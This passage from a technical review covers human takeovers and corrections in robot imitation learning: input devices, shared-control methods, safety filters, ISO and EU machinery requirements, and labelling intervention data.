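5. **Let the policy replan.** An action chunk computed before the takeover assumes that the arm and the connector are where they were then. Resuming it could drive the arm back into the problem the operator has just solved. The policy therefore needs a new camera image and a new prediction before it moves.

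Even a careful procedure does not make the takeover of a whole humanoid robot seamless. *ROVE* (2026) describes a procedure that needs two people. A supervisor pauses the policy when failure seems likely. An operator, wearing a motion-capture suit and a VR headset that shows the robot's camera view, matches his body and hands to the robot's pose as closely as he can. The supervisor then gives him control, while a filter smooths the commands to prevent abrupt changes in the joints. The team later cuts the pause out of the recording.

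Even skilled operators still hesitated, pulled the hand back or took time to get used to the robot's posture, which *ROVE* calls the *adaptation stage*. The filter could prevent a mechanical jolt, but it could not remove the operator's uncertainty from the recording. A policy trained with HG-DAgger, which treated every human action as correct, often became hesitant too. It did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations on both test tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster.

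### When the operator's hand does not match the robot's

Robot hands with many joints make alignment especially difficult. An operator whose hand is open may have to take over a robot hand that is gripping a drill. If the system immediately copies her open hand, the robot drops the drill.

In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this sudden change a "gesture jump". They measured it on a two-armed robot whose two hands each have 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). In each of ten trials, the operator got a firm grasp, let the robot run by itself, and then took over three times. With direct switching, the robot often dropped the tool or released the drill's trigger.

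The HandITL method applies relative motion to the fingers. It tracks the vectors from the wrist to each fingertip and from the thumb to the other fingertips. At each step, it searches for robot joint positions that reproduce the changes in these vectors since the takeover, so the robot's hand stays still if the operator's does. The search also favours firm pinches and smooth motion and penalises finger positions that would collide.

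In a task with a bread clip, where the operator's and robot's hands differed most, the average jump in the joint commands fell by 99.8%, from 0.0438 to 0.000068. With the drill it fell by about 99%. The robot kept a stable grasp in nearly every takeover.

A second test measured how well operators could work once they had control. Picking up and placing small parts took an average of 42.8 seconds with HandITL and 52.9 with direct teleoperation. Over ten trials, operators had to repeat a grasp once with HandITL and eight times with direct teleoperation. However, they pressed the drill's trigger successfully in only eight of ten trials with HandITL, compared with all ten with direct teleoperation. HandITL maps finger movements slightly differently, and operators needed time to adjust because they had no sense of touch. They were in control from the start of this test, so the results concern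 the finger mapping and not the damage done by a jump.

Li and colleagues also used HandITL to improve a policy already trained on 20 hours of demonstrations. On three long tasks, an added hour of corrections led to results that were 19% better on average than those from an added hour of demonstrations. This supports recording corrections, but it doesn't show how much the smooth takeover contributed, because no comparison policy was trained on corrections that contained jumps.

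HandITL has a second mode, called copilot, in which the policy keeps controlling the robot and the operator adds small adjustments. For the arms, it converts her wrist movements into small extra velocities, which fade to zero when she holds still, so no offset remains. Policies trained on copilot corrections generally did better than those trained on full takeovers, though each policy had only ten test runs per task. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to copilot recordings staying closer to situations the policy reaches by itself.

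### Input devices

The device determines how much an operator can express and feel. A *SpaceMouse* is a small knob that the operator pushes and twists to move the robot's gripper. With a VR controller, she moves the gripper by moving her hand in the air. A *leader arm* is a smaller copy of the robot arm whose joints the operator moves directly. The operator can also push the robot itself by a handle.

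Wu et al., Xu et al. and Li et al. all discuss the weaknesses of such devices, but none tested all four on the same task. The table below therefore compares their reasons and experience rather than measured scores.

| Device | Precision | Effort | Quality of the recorded correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceMouse | Adequate for simple arm paths, but cannot express finger movements | Easy to set up, but the mapping to the robot's motion is unintuitive in a sudden takeover | May begin with a short period of adjustment; the operator feels no contact forces |
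| VR controller | Allows free hand movement, but hides the robot's joint limits | Easy to set up; relative mapping can be unintuitive | The operator usually feels no contact forces; finger movements need gloves |
| Leader arm with force feedback | Controls every joint and conveys contact, though play in the gears can reduce fine precision | Motors support the device's weight, but the custom hardware is costly | Starts in alignment and respects the robot's joint limits |
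| Pushing the robot | Direct, with immediate feedback on the size of the correction | Requires physical force, and the operator must stand within the robot's reach | Can include the policy's command, the correction and the contact force |

The differences matter less for simpler robots. *ROVE* notes that a SpaceMouse or a leader arm can often provide smooth, effective corrections for an arm with an ordinary gripper. Pushing the robot gives unusually informative recordings, but it requires the operator to touch a machine controlled by a partly trained policy.

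### RoboCopilot's leader arms

Wu and colleagues built RoboCopilot around a pair of leader arms, which control a mobile robot with two arms of its own. The link is *bilateral*, meaning that forces pass in both directions. For each joint, let θ_L and θ_F be the angles of the leader and of the robot arm that follows it, and let v_L and v_F be their speeds. The motor torques are

- leader: τ_L = aK(θ_F − θ_L) + bD(v_F − v_L);
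- robot: τ_F = K(θ_L − θ_F) + D(v_L − v_F).

The term with K acts like a spring that pulls the two joints towards the same angle, and the term with D acts like a damper that reduces differences in speed. The factors a and b scale down what the operator feels. If a = 0.2 and a stationary robot joint is pressing against a table with a torque of 10 newton-metres, the matching leader joint pushes back with 2 newton-metres.

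While the policy runs, the leader follows the robot instead of controlling it. RoboCopilot makes the leader stiff during this time so that it stays close to the robot's pose. When the operator takes over, RoboCopilot reduces the stiffness so that she can move the leader without much effort. Exoskeletons worn on the arms could in principle follow the robot in the same way, but the policy would then move the operator's own arms, which Wu and colleagues consider potentially unsafe.

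Wu and colleagues compared policies trained on demonstrations with policies trained partly on corrections. The correction results below come from policies retrained from scratch on both the initial demonstrations and the interactive data.

| Task | Recordings used | Success with demonstrations only | Success with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking metal beams | 36 | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| Carrying a beam to a distant bin | 20 | 58.3% | 91.7% |
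| Four-stage kitchen task | 45 | 0% | 30% |

In the kitchen task, the robot had to open a cabinet, pick up a toy tomato, put it in a pot and turn the correct dial. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 15 to 45 did not help it complete the whole sequence. With corrections, the success rate rose to 30%, although a person had controlled the robot for only 52% of the steps in the data.

The difference in the beam-picking task is about two of the 18 test positions, so it may be due to chance. In the carrying task, operators also chose starting positions where the current policy failed, which probably contributed to the gain. The results support collecting corrections, but because all the training data came through RoboCopilot's own leader arms, they do not show that leader arms produce better corrections than another device would.

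### Adding a correction instead of taking over

With Compliant Residual DAgger, the operator pushes a handle near the robot's gripper while the policy continues to send commands. An *admittance controller*, which converts measured forces into motion, lets the arm yield like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre. A push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, therefore moves the arm about 1 cm from the policy's intended position.

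The operator can feel where the policy is trying to go, and the correction grows or shrinks with the force she applies. She presses a button to mark when each correction begins and ends. The system records the policy's command, her correction and the contact force, because the arm's position alone can mislead. For example, if she helps the robot press a book against a shelf, the robot may not press hard enough when it replays the position without her push.

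Xu and colleagues use these recordings to train a *residual policy*, a small learned correction added to the output of an unchanged base policy. The base policy makes a new prediction once a second, while the residual policy runs 50 times a second and also receives the force readings. The residual policy outputs a change in position and a target contact force for the arm.

They tested this on flipping books upright on a shelf and on fitting a belt around two pulleys, with 50 recorded correction episodes per task and 20 test runs per policy. The success rate rose from 40% to 100% with the books and from 20% to 70% with the belt.

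To separate the effect of the pushes from the effect of the residual policy, they trained the same kind of residual on ordinary takeovers made with the same handle. Its success rates were 45 percentage points lower with the books and 30 points lower with the belt. The residual trained on takeovers sometimes made large, noisy movements, such as pulling the fingers away from a book too early. This is the most direct evidence here that how a person intervenes affects what a policy learns. However, the takeover condition also made the arm go slack suddenly, which a better takeover system might avoid.

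Force information also mattered, as the best methods without it were 45 points behind with the books and 20 points behind with the belt. A residual trained once on all 50 episodes always succeeded in flipping the books, while one updated in several small batches always failed. The operator had to make larger and larger corrections during the small-batch training.

Pushing suits policies that are nearly right. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, moving the arm 20 cm off course would take 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kg. Xu and colleagues recommend waiting until the base policy succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time. If the robot is heading for the wrong object, the operator needs to take full control.

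### Varying the robot's authority

A fixed share of control suits some parts of a task better than others. *A Learning-based Shared Control Architecture for Interactive Task Execution* (Abi Farraj, Osa and colleagues, 2017) guides the operator more strongly where expert demonstrations follow nearly the same path, since that path probably matters. The operator should be free to choose where the demonstrations spread out.

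The robot follows a device in the operator's hand, and the program influences its motion by exerting force on that device. A virtual spring pulls the device towards the average demonstrated path. Its stiffness in each direction is

k = k₀e^(−cσ),

where k₀ is the maximum stiffness, σ is the variance of the demonstrations in that direction, and c sets how quickly the guidance weakens. Take k₀ = 500 newtons per metre. Where the demonstrations nearly agree and cσ = 0.1, the stiffness is about 452, and a deviation of 2 cm meets a force of 9 newtons. Where they differ widely and cσ = 3, the stiffness is about 25, and the same deviation meets only 0.5 newtons. The operator can overrule the guidance in both places, but has to push harder in the first.

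Abi Farraj and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of a robot arm reaching for an object, then raised the object by 16 cm so that the learned path would be wrong. They added each new shared run to the data. Over five runs the operator's force fell, apart from a slight rise in the fourth, and the planned path came to resemble the one she wanted.

This was a small demonstration, not a user study, and the team did not analyse whether changing the stiffness during a movement could make the system unstable. Demonstrations that agree with each other also may not suit a new situation. The variance measures the spread of the old paths, so it may not rise when an object is in a new place, and the guidance can then be both stiff and wrong.

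Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, in *SARI*, address this problem for people who use a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. Such a user may open the same fridge every day, and SARI learns to help from those repetitions, without a list of tasks prepared in advance. It blends the commands as

a = βa_robot + (1 − β)a_human,

so β is the robot's share, equal to 1 − α in the earlier formula.

One network infers the current task from the user's recent commands and the robot's positions. A second network proposes the action the user took in similar past situations. A third, the *discriminator*, estimates how familiar the current behaviour is. It learns by comparing real recordings with artificially distorted ones. β rises with familiarity, so unfamiliar behaviour returns control to the user. The first network receives the user's commands but not the robot's assistance, because otherwise the robot's own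 movement towards the fridge could count as evidence that the user wanted the fridge. SARI retrains between uses, so new tasks can become familiar.

The main danger is that the robot takes a new task for an old one. Let g be the old goal, g* the new one, and d the distance between them. Jonnavittula and colleagues prove a limit on how far from g* the robot ends up, in expectation. If the discriminator is so confident that β reaches its permitted maximum β_max, the limit is

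β_max × d.

With β_max = 0.8 and a cup 10 cm from the old goal, the robot may therefore stop up to 8 cm from the cup. If the expected β is below the maximum, the limit is

E[β] × σ_D² / (σ_D² + σ_H²) × d,

where E[β] is the robot's expected share, σ_D measures the noise in the user's past commands and σ_H the noise in the current ones. Precise past commands make the limit smaller, because new behaviour is then easier to recognise as new.

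E[β] falls quickly as the goals move apart. With both noise levels set to 1, as in one of their simulations, the limit is about 11 cm for goals 1 m apart and about 1 mm for goals 5 m apart. It also shrinks to zero when the two goals coincide. The worst case is therefore a new goal close to an old one but not the same, such as a second cup beside the usual one.

The proof assumes that the robot has learned the user's past behaviour perfectly, that the user's commands follow the direct route to the goal with normally distributed noise, and that the discriminator gives exact likelihoods. Simulations with a trained system matched the second limit closely and stayed well within the first. The limits apply to the robot's final position, so they do not rule out a collision on the way.

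Jonnavittula and colleagues also ran three user studies, the last a pilot with a disabled person who regularly uses such an arm. They report that SARI matched existing methods on known tasks and did better on new ones. Lowering β_max would reduce the worst-case error further, but the user would then have to steer more, even on tasks the robot had learned well.

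## Protecting people within the robot's reach

A robot can complete its task and still hurt someone. A run counts as a failure if the arm drops a connector harmlessly on the bench, but as a success if the arm inserts the connector while its elbow hits a colleague leaning over the bench. Success rates, critics and failure detectors all concern the task. Even the "risk" that triggers a call to the operator in ThriftyDAgger is only an estimate of the chance that the robot will not finish the task.

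The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery sold in the EU, defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury. It protects every "exposed person", meaning anyone wholly or partly inside the zone where the machine could hurt them. With a robot that learns from takeovers, this includes both the operator and bystanders. The operator has a stop button and knows that the policy is only partly trained, but may have a hand on the robot's arm. Bystanders may not know that the robot is learning.

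### Why a watchful operator is not enough

Suppose the operator needs one second to notice that the arm is moving wrongly, decide to act and press the button. In that second, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 25 cm, and one moving at 1 m/s travels a metre. If the arm then slows evenly over 0.3 seconds, it travels about another 4 cm or 15 cm. At either speed, the gripper would hit a bystander's hand 20 cm ahead of it before the arm begins to slow.

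If a person walks toward the arm at 1.6 m/s while it approaches them at 1 m/s, the gap shrinks by 2.6 m in the one second before the arm starts braking.

A one-second response is also optimistic for someone who has been watching a mostly successful robot for two hours, and impossible for an operator who has to come over from another bench when the robot signals for help. The regulation requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration, but human gating depends on it. It also requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, never to replace them. Takeovers can therefore be used to teach the robot, but protecting people requires a faster safeguard.

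Manufacturers must first remove hazards through design, then add protective measures for those that remain, and only then warn users about what is left. For a robot arm that learns, that means choosing a light arm with a rounded gripper before relying on sensors, and installing sensors before putting up a warning sign.

### Protective measures in the industrial standards

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers its installation in a workplace, and both parts received new editions in 2025. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, deals with robots that share a space with people. It describes four protective measures:

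- *Safety-rated monitored stop.* The robot stops before a person enters the shared space and holds still while the person is there. If it moves, a separate monitor cuts the power. This suits an operator who has to reset the scene between runs.
- *Hand guiding.* The person moves the robot with a device near the gripper while holding down a switch, and the robot stops if the person lets go.
- *Speed and separation monitoring.* Sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that distance becomes too short.
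- *Power and force limiting.* The robot may touch a person, but only with a force and pressure below set limits.

These functions run on hardware and software whose reliability the manufacturer has to demonstrate. They don't depend on the policy, so they keep working when its output is nonsense.

Some correction methods fit none of the four neatly. In Compliant Residual DAgger, for example, the operator pushes an arm that the policy is still driving. This resembles hand guiding, but hand guiding assumes that the robot moves only as the person directs, so an operator who pushes against an active policy also needs limits on the robot's force and speed.

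The 2025 editions of ISO 10218 include most of the content of the 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. The Robot Report says Part 1's requirements for robots in collaborative applications came from ISO/TS 15066, and Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* also reports that the revision incorporates the specification. ANSI's package *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2* still contains the 2016 specification alongside both 2025 editions. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* predicts that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a standard of its own. An engineer starting today would work from the 2025 editions and use the specification as a supplement.

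According to IDEC, a maker of safety components, the standard also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". The change makes sense because a weak, slow arm may be harmless with a foam gripper but dangerous with a screwdriver. Teaching a robot a new task can therefore create a new application, even if nobody changes the robot.

Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, Class 1 covers very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their control systems face lighter reliability requirements. All other industrial robots, which should be the vast majority, belong to Class 2 and face the usual, stricter requirements.

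Many robots in interactive learning research fall partly or wholly outside Part 2. Its scope (ISO, 2025) excludes service robots and consumer products that the public can reach, healthcare, and aids for people with physical impairments. It also excludes mobility hazards when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform. The standard therefore does not cover the wheelchair-mounted arm in SARI, or the hazards created when RoboCopilot's two-armed robot drives around.

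### Working out a separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring needs a minimum distance at which the robot must begin to stop. It has to cover everything that can happen until the robot is still:

S = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + ½v_r t_b + C.

Here v_h is the person's walking speed and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The sensors and controller take t_r to react, and the robot then takes t_b to brake. C is a margin for measurement error and an outstretched arm that the sensor has not yet detected. The factor ½ assumes that the robot slows at a constant rate, so its average speed while braking is half its initial speed.

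In this example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 s, a braking time of 0.3 s and a margin of 0.20 m. These values are illustrative, not limits from a standard.

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m.
- The robot covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m before it starts to brake.
- It covers another ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 m while braking.
- With the margin, the total is 0.965 m, or about 0.97 m.

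Two thirds of this distance comes from the person's movement. The robot's speed still matters a lot, because a faster robot takes longer to stop and the person keeps walking while it does. The table below assumes the same braking rate, so the braking time grows with the robot's speed.

| Robot speed | Braking time | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Margin | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
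| 0.25 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.40 m | 0.04 m | 0.20 m | 0.64 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.64 m | 0.125 m | 0.20 m | 0.97 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.12 m | 0.40 m | 0.20 m | 1.72 m |

Replacing the sensor's 0.1 s reaction time with an operator's 1 s raises the required distance at 0.5 m/s from 0.97 m to about 2.9 m, which few workbenches allow for.

An operator who guides the arm by hand is always closer to it than any of these distances. Separation monitoring can still protect bystanders, but the operator has to rely on limits on contact.

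### From a force limit to a speed limit

A limit on contact force is hard to enforce directly, because the force of an impact peaks within milliseconds and the robot may not react in time. It therefore has to be converted into a limit on the robot's speed before contact.

A simple model treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k that lies between two masses, the robot's moving mass m_r and the mass m_h of the body part. What counts in the collision is their combined *effective mass*,

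μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h).

If the robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest, the energy available to compress the spring is ½μv². A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the peak force, F = v√(kμ), and therefore the highest permissible speed:

v_max = F_max / √(kμ).

Suppose the force limit for a hand is 100 newtons, the hand has a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, and the moving part of the arm has a mass of 10 kg. The effective mass is then 0.57 kg and v_max is about 0.49 m/s. Because the hand is light, it recoils on impact, which reduces the contact force.

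If the robot comes down on a hand lying on a table, the hand cannot recoil. The effective mass is then the robot's full 10 kg, and v_max falls to 100 / √(75,000 × 10) = 0.12 m/s. The same arm can safely move four times faster in open space than above a table. When the hand is trapped, the motors also keep pushing after the impact, so the robot needs a limit on motor force and a way to back off.

The model does not account for pressure, which the specification also limits because a force of 100 newtons does very different damage from a padded surface than from the tip of a screwdriver.

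### Safety filters

Separation monitoring usually slows or stops the whole robot. A *safety filter* is a layer outside the learned policy that alters or blocks commands that would break a safety constraint. It can let the robot keep working and change only what is dangerous. Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*, which Zhang and Tron (2026) explain and then adapt in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*.

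The designer first chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive whenever the robot's situation x is safe. The set of situations with h(x) ≥ 0 is the *safe set*. For example, h could be the distance between the gripper and a person's hand, minus the smallest distance allowed.

Checking that h is still positive is not enough, because a fast arm may already be unable to stop. The filter therefore limits how quickly h may fall. In the simplest version, the condition is

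dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h is large, and the robot may approach quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate of approach, and at h = 0 the robot may not go any closer.

At each control step, the filter then looks for the permitted command u that is nearest to the command u_ref from the policy or the operator:

minimise ½‖u − u_ref‖², subject to the condition above.

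This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. A computer can solve a small one fast enough for real-time control. If u_ref already meets the condition, the filter does not change it.

Suppose a gripper moves along a line towards a stationary hand at speed u and must stay at least 0.3 m away. Then h is the distance minus 0.3 m, dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ γh. With γ = 1 per second and a policy that always asks for 0.4 m/s, the filter does the following:

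| Distance to the hand | h | Highest permitted speed | Speed executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A command to retreat always passes unchanged. The constant γ determines when the filter intervenes and how hard it brakes. With γ = 4, the filter would not intervene until h had fallen to 0.1 m, and it would then brake at up to 1.6 m/s² instead of 0.4 m/s².

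Real motors cannot change speed instantly, so Zhang and Tron use a version that limits acceleration:

d²h/dt² ≥ −k₁h − k₂(dh/dt).

A robot 0.5 m from the boundary and approaching it at 0.5 m/s must already be braking at 0.5 m/s² or more if k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2. If both constants are 4, it may continue at constant speed for the moment. Both settings keep the robot in the safe set, but they would feel very different to someone standing next to it.

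The guarantee holds only if the robot starts in the safe set, the model of its motion is accurate, and a permitted command exists. The last condition can fail when people move. If the hand approaches the gripper at speed w, the limit becomes u ≤ γh − w. With w = 1.6 m/s and h = 0.5 m, the gripper would have to retreat at 1.1 m/s. If its top speed is 0.5 m/s, the quadratic program has no solution, and the designer needs to decide beforehand what the robot does in that case. No filter can stop a person from walking into a robot, so the robot should also be slow and weak enough that contact is harmless.

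This kind of filter also does not guarantee that the arm will reach its goal or move smoothly on the way, and ensuring that learned motion is stable is a separate problem.

### Safety-aware shared control

*Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) gave an early demonstration that such a layer can help a person teach. Twenty people steered a simulated lunar lander, which tips over easily, across open ground, past moving obstacles and through a narrow passage. In each environment, each person made ten attempts alone and ten with assistance.

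The assisting program had no information about where the person wanted to go. On its own, it would have kept the lander hovering upright and clear of obstacles. When the lander came too close to an obstacle, the program took control. Otherwise, it compared the person's command with its own, let the person's command through if the two pointed in broadly the same direction, and replaced it with zero if they did not. This method is cruder than a control barrier function and has no proof of safety. The program penalizes dangerous states, using a model of the lander learned from data, and Broad and colleagues chose the distance that counted as too close by trial.

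Participants nevertheless completed 96.0% of attempts safely with assistance and 38.5% without. In the narrow passage, those who began without assistance failed every unassisted attempt, while those who had first practised with it succeeded in 18% of theirs. Across all three environments, the two groups' unassisted success rates differed by 12 percentage points, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.06).

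Broad and colleagues then trained a policy on the assisted demonstrations by behaviour cloning. In the narrow passage, the policy hit the obstacles when it flew alone and avoided them when the safety program stayed on, so a robot trained with such a program should keep it on afterwards. They show ten successful flights with the program in each of the two environments with obstacles but give no success rate, so the test shows that the combination can work but not how reliably.

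### A filter that only advises

Zhang and Tron use the same mathematics to advise the operator, and they leave her in full control. A person flies a drone with a small motorised stylus. The computer calculates the safe command nearest to hers but doesn't send it to the drone. It pushes the stylus with a force proportional to the difference,

F = k_f(u_safe − u_operator),

where k_f sets the overall strength. The closer she comes to an obstacle, the harder the stylus pushes back, and she can always overrule it.

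People differ in how early and how firmly they want such a push. The constants k₁ and k₂ set its timing and strength, but few users could tune them by hand. Zhang and Tron let the user replay a recorded flight, feel the forces again and turn them up or down at a few chosen moments. Gaussian process regression, a statistical method, estimates the adjustments between those moments. The system then tunes k₁ and k₂, separately for different kinds of obstacle, so that the calculated forces match the requested ones as closely as possible.

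In a simulated flight, the average squared difference between the calculated and the desired force fell by 19.4% with one pair of constants for all obstacles, and by 23.1% with separate pairs for the two most relevant kinds. Zhang and Tron attribute the remaining mismatch, which is most of it, to the user's changes varying from moment to moment, which a few fixed constants cannot reproduce. They measured the fit on the 358 training samples, all from one flight, so the figures don't show whether the settings would suit another flight. With a real drone, the user asked for a stronger push near one obstacle, none near another and a weaker one near a third, and the learned forces followed this pattern. They treat that test only as a demonstration because no two manual flights are alike.

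Personal settings are reasonable for advice, because the operator bears the consequences of ignoring it, but they are a poor basis for protecting bystanders. An operator who finds the push annoying near a doorway can turn it off there, and people coming through the door have no control over that choice. Preferences should therefore change how the robot warns the operator, while a separate layer restricts what the robot does, using limits the operator cannot adjust.

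### What learning adds

An engineer assessing an ordinary robot cell can read its program and list the motions the robot will make. A learned policy provides no such list, and each retraining may change how the robot moves, so an assessment based on earlier motions may no longer apply.

Assessing the robot's fixed limits is safer than assessing its policy. The engineer assumes that the policy may issue any command and checks that the fixed layer still keeps speed, force and working area within acceptable bounds. The assessment remains valid after retraining as long as the bounds, tools and surroundings stay the same. If the operator teaches the arm to pick up a knife, the force calculation no longer holds, even though no setting has changed. Tests before release can find a bad policy, but people's safety should not depend on those tests finding every fault.

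A filter also changes the training data. Suppose the operator commands 0.4 m/s near a colleague and the filter reduces this to 0.1 m/s. A policy trained on the commanded speed learns to output 0.4 m/s there and depends on the filter to slow it down. A policy trained on the executed speed learns to move slowly there, which may be fine if its inputs show the colleague. But if only a separate floor scanner detected him, the policy is trained on fast and slow recordings of what looks like the same scene, with nothing in its inputs to explain the difference.

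The lander study indicates the size of this effect. On open ground, successful flights averaged 15.5 seconds without assistance and 27.0 seconds with it, and the craft's final speed fell by two thirds. Some of that is an improvement, since many unassisted flights ended with the lander tilted and out of control. But a policy cloned from the assisted flights learns the safety program's caution along with the pilot's skill. If engineers record both the command and the executed action, and mark the steps in which the filter was active, they can at least separate the two later. Interpreting an operator's correction that comes late or meets resistance is a separate data problem.

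Perception errors are more dangerous, because the filter calculates h from sensor data. If a camera overestimates the distance to a hand by 15 cm, a filter set to 30 cm will let the robot come within 15 cm of the hand without registering a violation. If the software fails to recognise a person crouching behind a box, h stays large and the filter lets every command through. Delay has a similar effect, since a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s is 16 cm closer after a tenth of a second.

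Neither of the two studies tests this problem. Broad and colleagues' simulation gave the program the exact position of every obstacle. In Zhang and Tron's simulation, the software supplied correct labels for every object in the picture, and for the real drone a motion-capture system measured the positions of the drone and the obstacles. Their simulated camera system uses a typical near distance for each object instead of the nearest one, to avoid reacting to stray pixels. That is sensible for a tree, but the nearest few pixels of a person may be an outstretched hand.

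### What European law requires

The European Union's machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It allows machines to learn ("self-evolving behaviour") within limits. The risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the intended evolution of that behaviour. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could create a hazard, including during the machine's learning phase. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

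Manufacturers must also make it possible to keep data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year, and a log of interventions and uploaded versions of safety software for five years. Authorities can request both to check that the machine complies.

The strictest rules apply to components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The manufacturer must use an assessment procedure that involves an independent body. A network that detects people and keeps learning on site would probably need this assessment, while a policy that only inserts connectors behind a fixed safety layer would not. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep learning out of the safety layer.

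The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a policy that engineers retrain overnight and install by hand, or only one that changes by itself during operation. The regulation exempts machinery specially built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. This exemption covers some of the robots in the studies so far, but it would not obviously cover an ordinary industrial arm that a company trains on its own production line.

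The rules are also still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the European Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the machinery rules, with effect by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that this is meant to spare manufacturers a second assessment under the AI Act. EUROGIP adds that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the machinery regulation. Until they do, manufacturers may use the standards written for the AI Act, but the machinery regulation's basic safety requirements apply in full regardless.

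### Robots that fall over when the power goes off

All these measures depend on the robot being able to stop. When an ordinary arm loses power, its brakes lock the joints and it stays where it is. A humanoid that balances on two legs needs its motors to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts power may make it fall on someone. When a rigid post 1.7 m tall tips over, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A humanoid would crumple and land less hard, but anyone closer to it than its own height is still in danger.

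Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots in industrial workplaces. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by the British trade association MTA, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces. ISO now has a committee draft of ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, gives May 2028 as the approximate target for publication. A second part, on installing such robots in workplaces, is to follow.

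The draft excludes robots whose operator has sole control of their speed and direction of travel. It therefore doesn't cover a humanoid that a person always steers, but it appears to cover one that walks under its own policy between takeovers.

Until the standard exists, manufacturers must design their own safe stop. European law requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it allows the stop to trigger protective movements first. A humanoid might freeze its arms, keep balancing, lower itself to the ground and only then switch off its motors. The law also requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation, which is harder to achieve because lowering the robot takes energy. A reserve battery would help, but the balance controller would still have to work throughout the descent. The controller is therefore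 part of the safety system, and if it keeps learning, it may need the independent assessment that a fixed controller could avoid.

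## Interpreting what an intervention says

When the operator takes over from the arm, she gives no reasons. The recording shows only when she took over and what she did next, so engineers have to infer the rest. They usually assume that her actions are worth copying, that the policy's actions just before the takeover were bad, and that the policy behaved acceptably during the long stretches when she left it alone.

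Each assumption can be wrong. The supervisor may steer clumsily at first, take over as a precaution when nothing was wrong, or miss a mistake because she was looking elsewhere. The last two assumptions also depend on human gating, in which she decides when to take over. If a detector such as AutoIntervene's triggers the takeover instead, its start depends on the detector's threshold, and the lack of a takeover may mean only that the detector's score stayed below that threshold.

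Her commands are easiest to interpret when she has full control. In the earlier example of an even blend, the policy commands 10 mm/s and she wants 6 mm/s, so she has to command 2 mm/s. A policy that copies her command learns the 2 mm/s she used to offset its own command, not the 6 mm/s she wanted.

### Four labels for one recording

Engineers can record these assumptions by giving each time step one of four labels. The table shows a run in which the policy sends ten commands a second and the engineers treat the last 1.5 seconds before a takeover as suspect.

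| Time | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier session | The operator performs the whole task | Demonstration |
| 0–18.5 s | The arm carries the connector to the socket; at 18 s the connector catches on the rim and tilts | Autonomous execution |
| 18.5–20 s | The arm keeps pushing the tilted connector | Pre-intervention window |
| 20–26 s | The operator backs off, straightens the connector and inserts it | Intervention |
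| 26–30 s | The arm lets go and moves on | Autonomous execution |

The *pre-intervention window* is the short stretch of policy control just before a takeover. Its length is a guess, and in this run it is slightly too short. The connector tilted half a second before the window began, so the tilt counts as acceptable behaviour. A five-second window would include the tilt, but also three seconds of faultless carrying. The exact time of each takeover is worth storing because engineers can then change the window later without making new recordings.

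### Learning from takeovers and from their absence

HG-DAgger uses only the demonstrations and interventions. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which also uses the policy's own driving. EIL assumes that the operator regards some combinations of situation and action as good enough, does nothing while the robot stays within them, and takes over to bring it back as soon as it leaves them.

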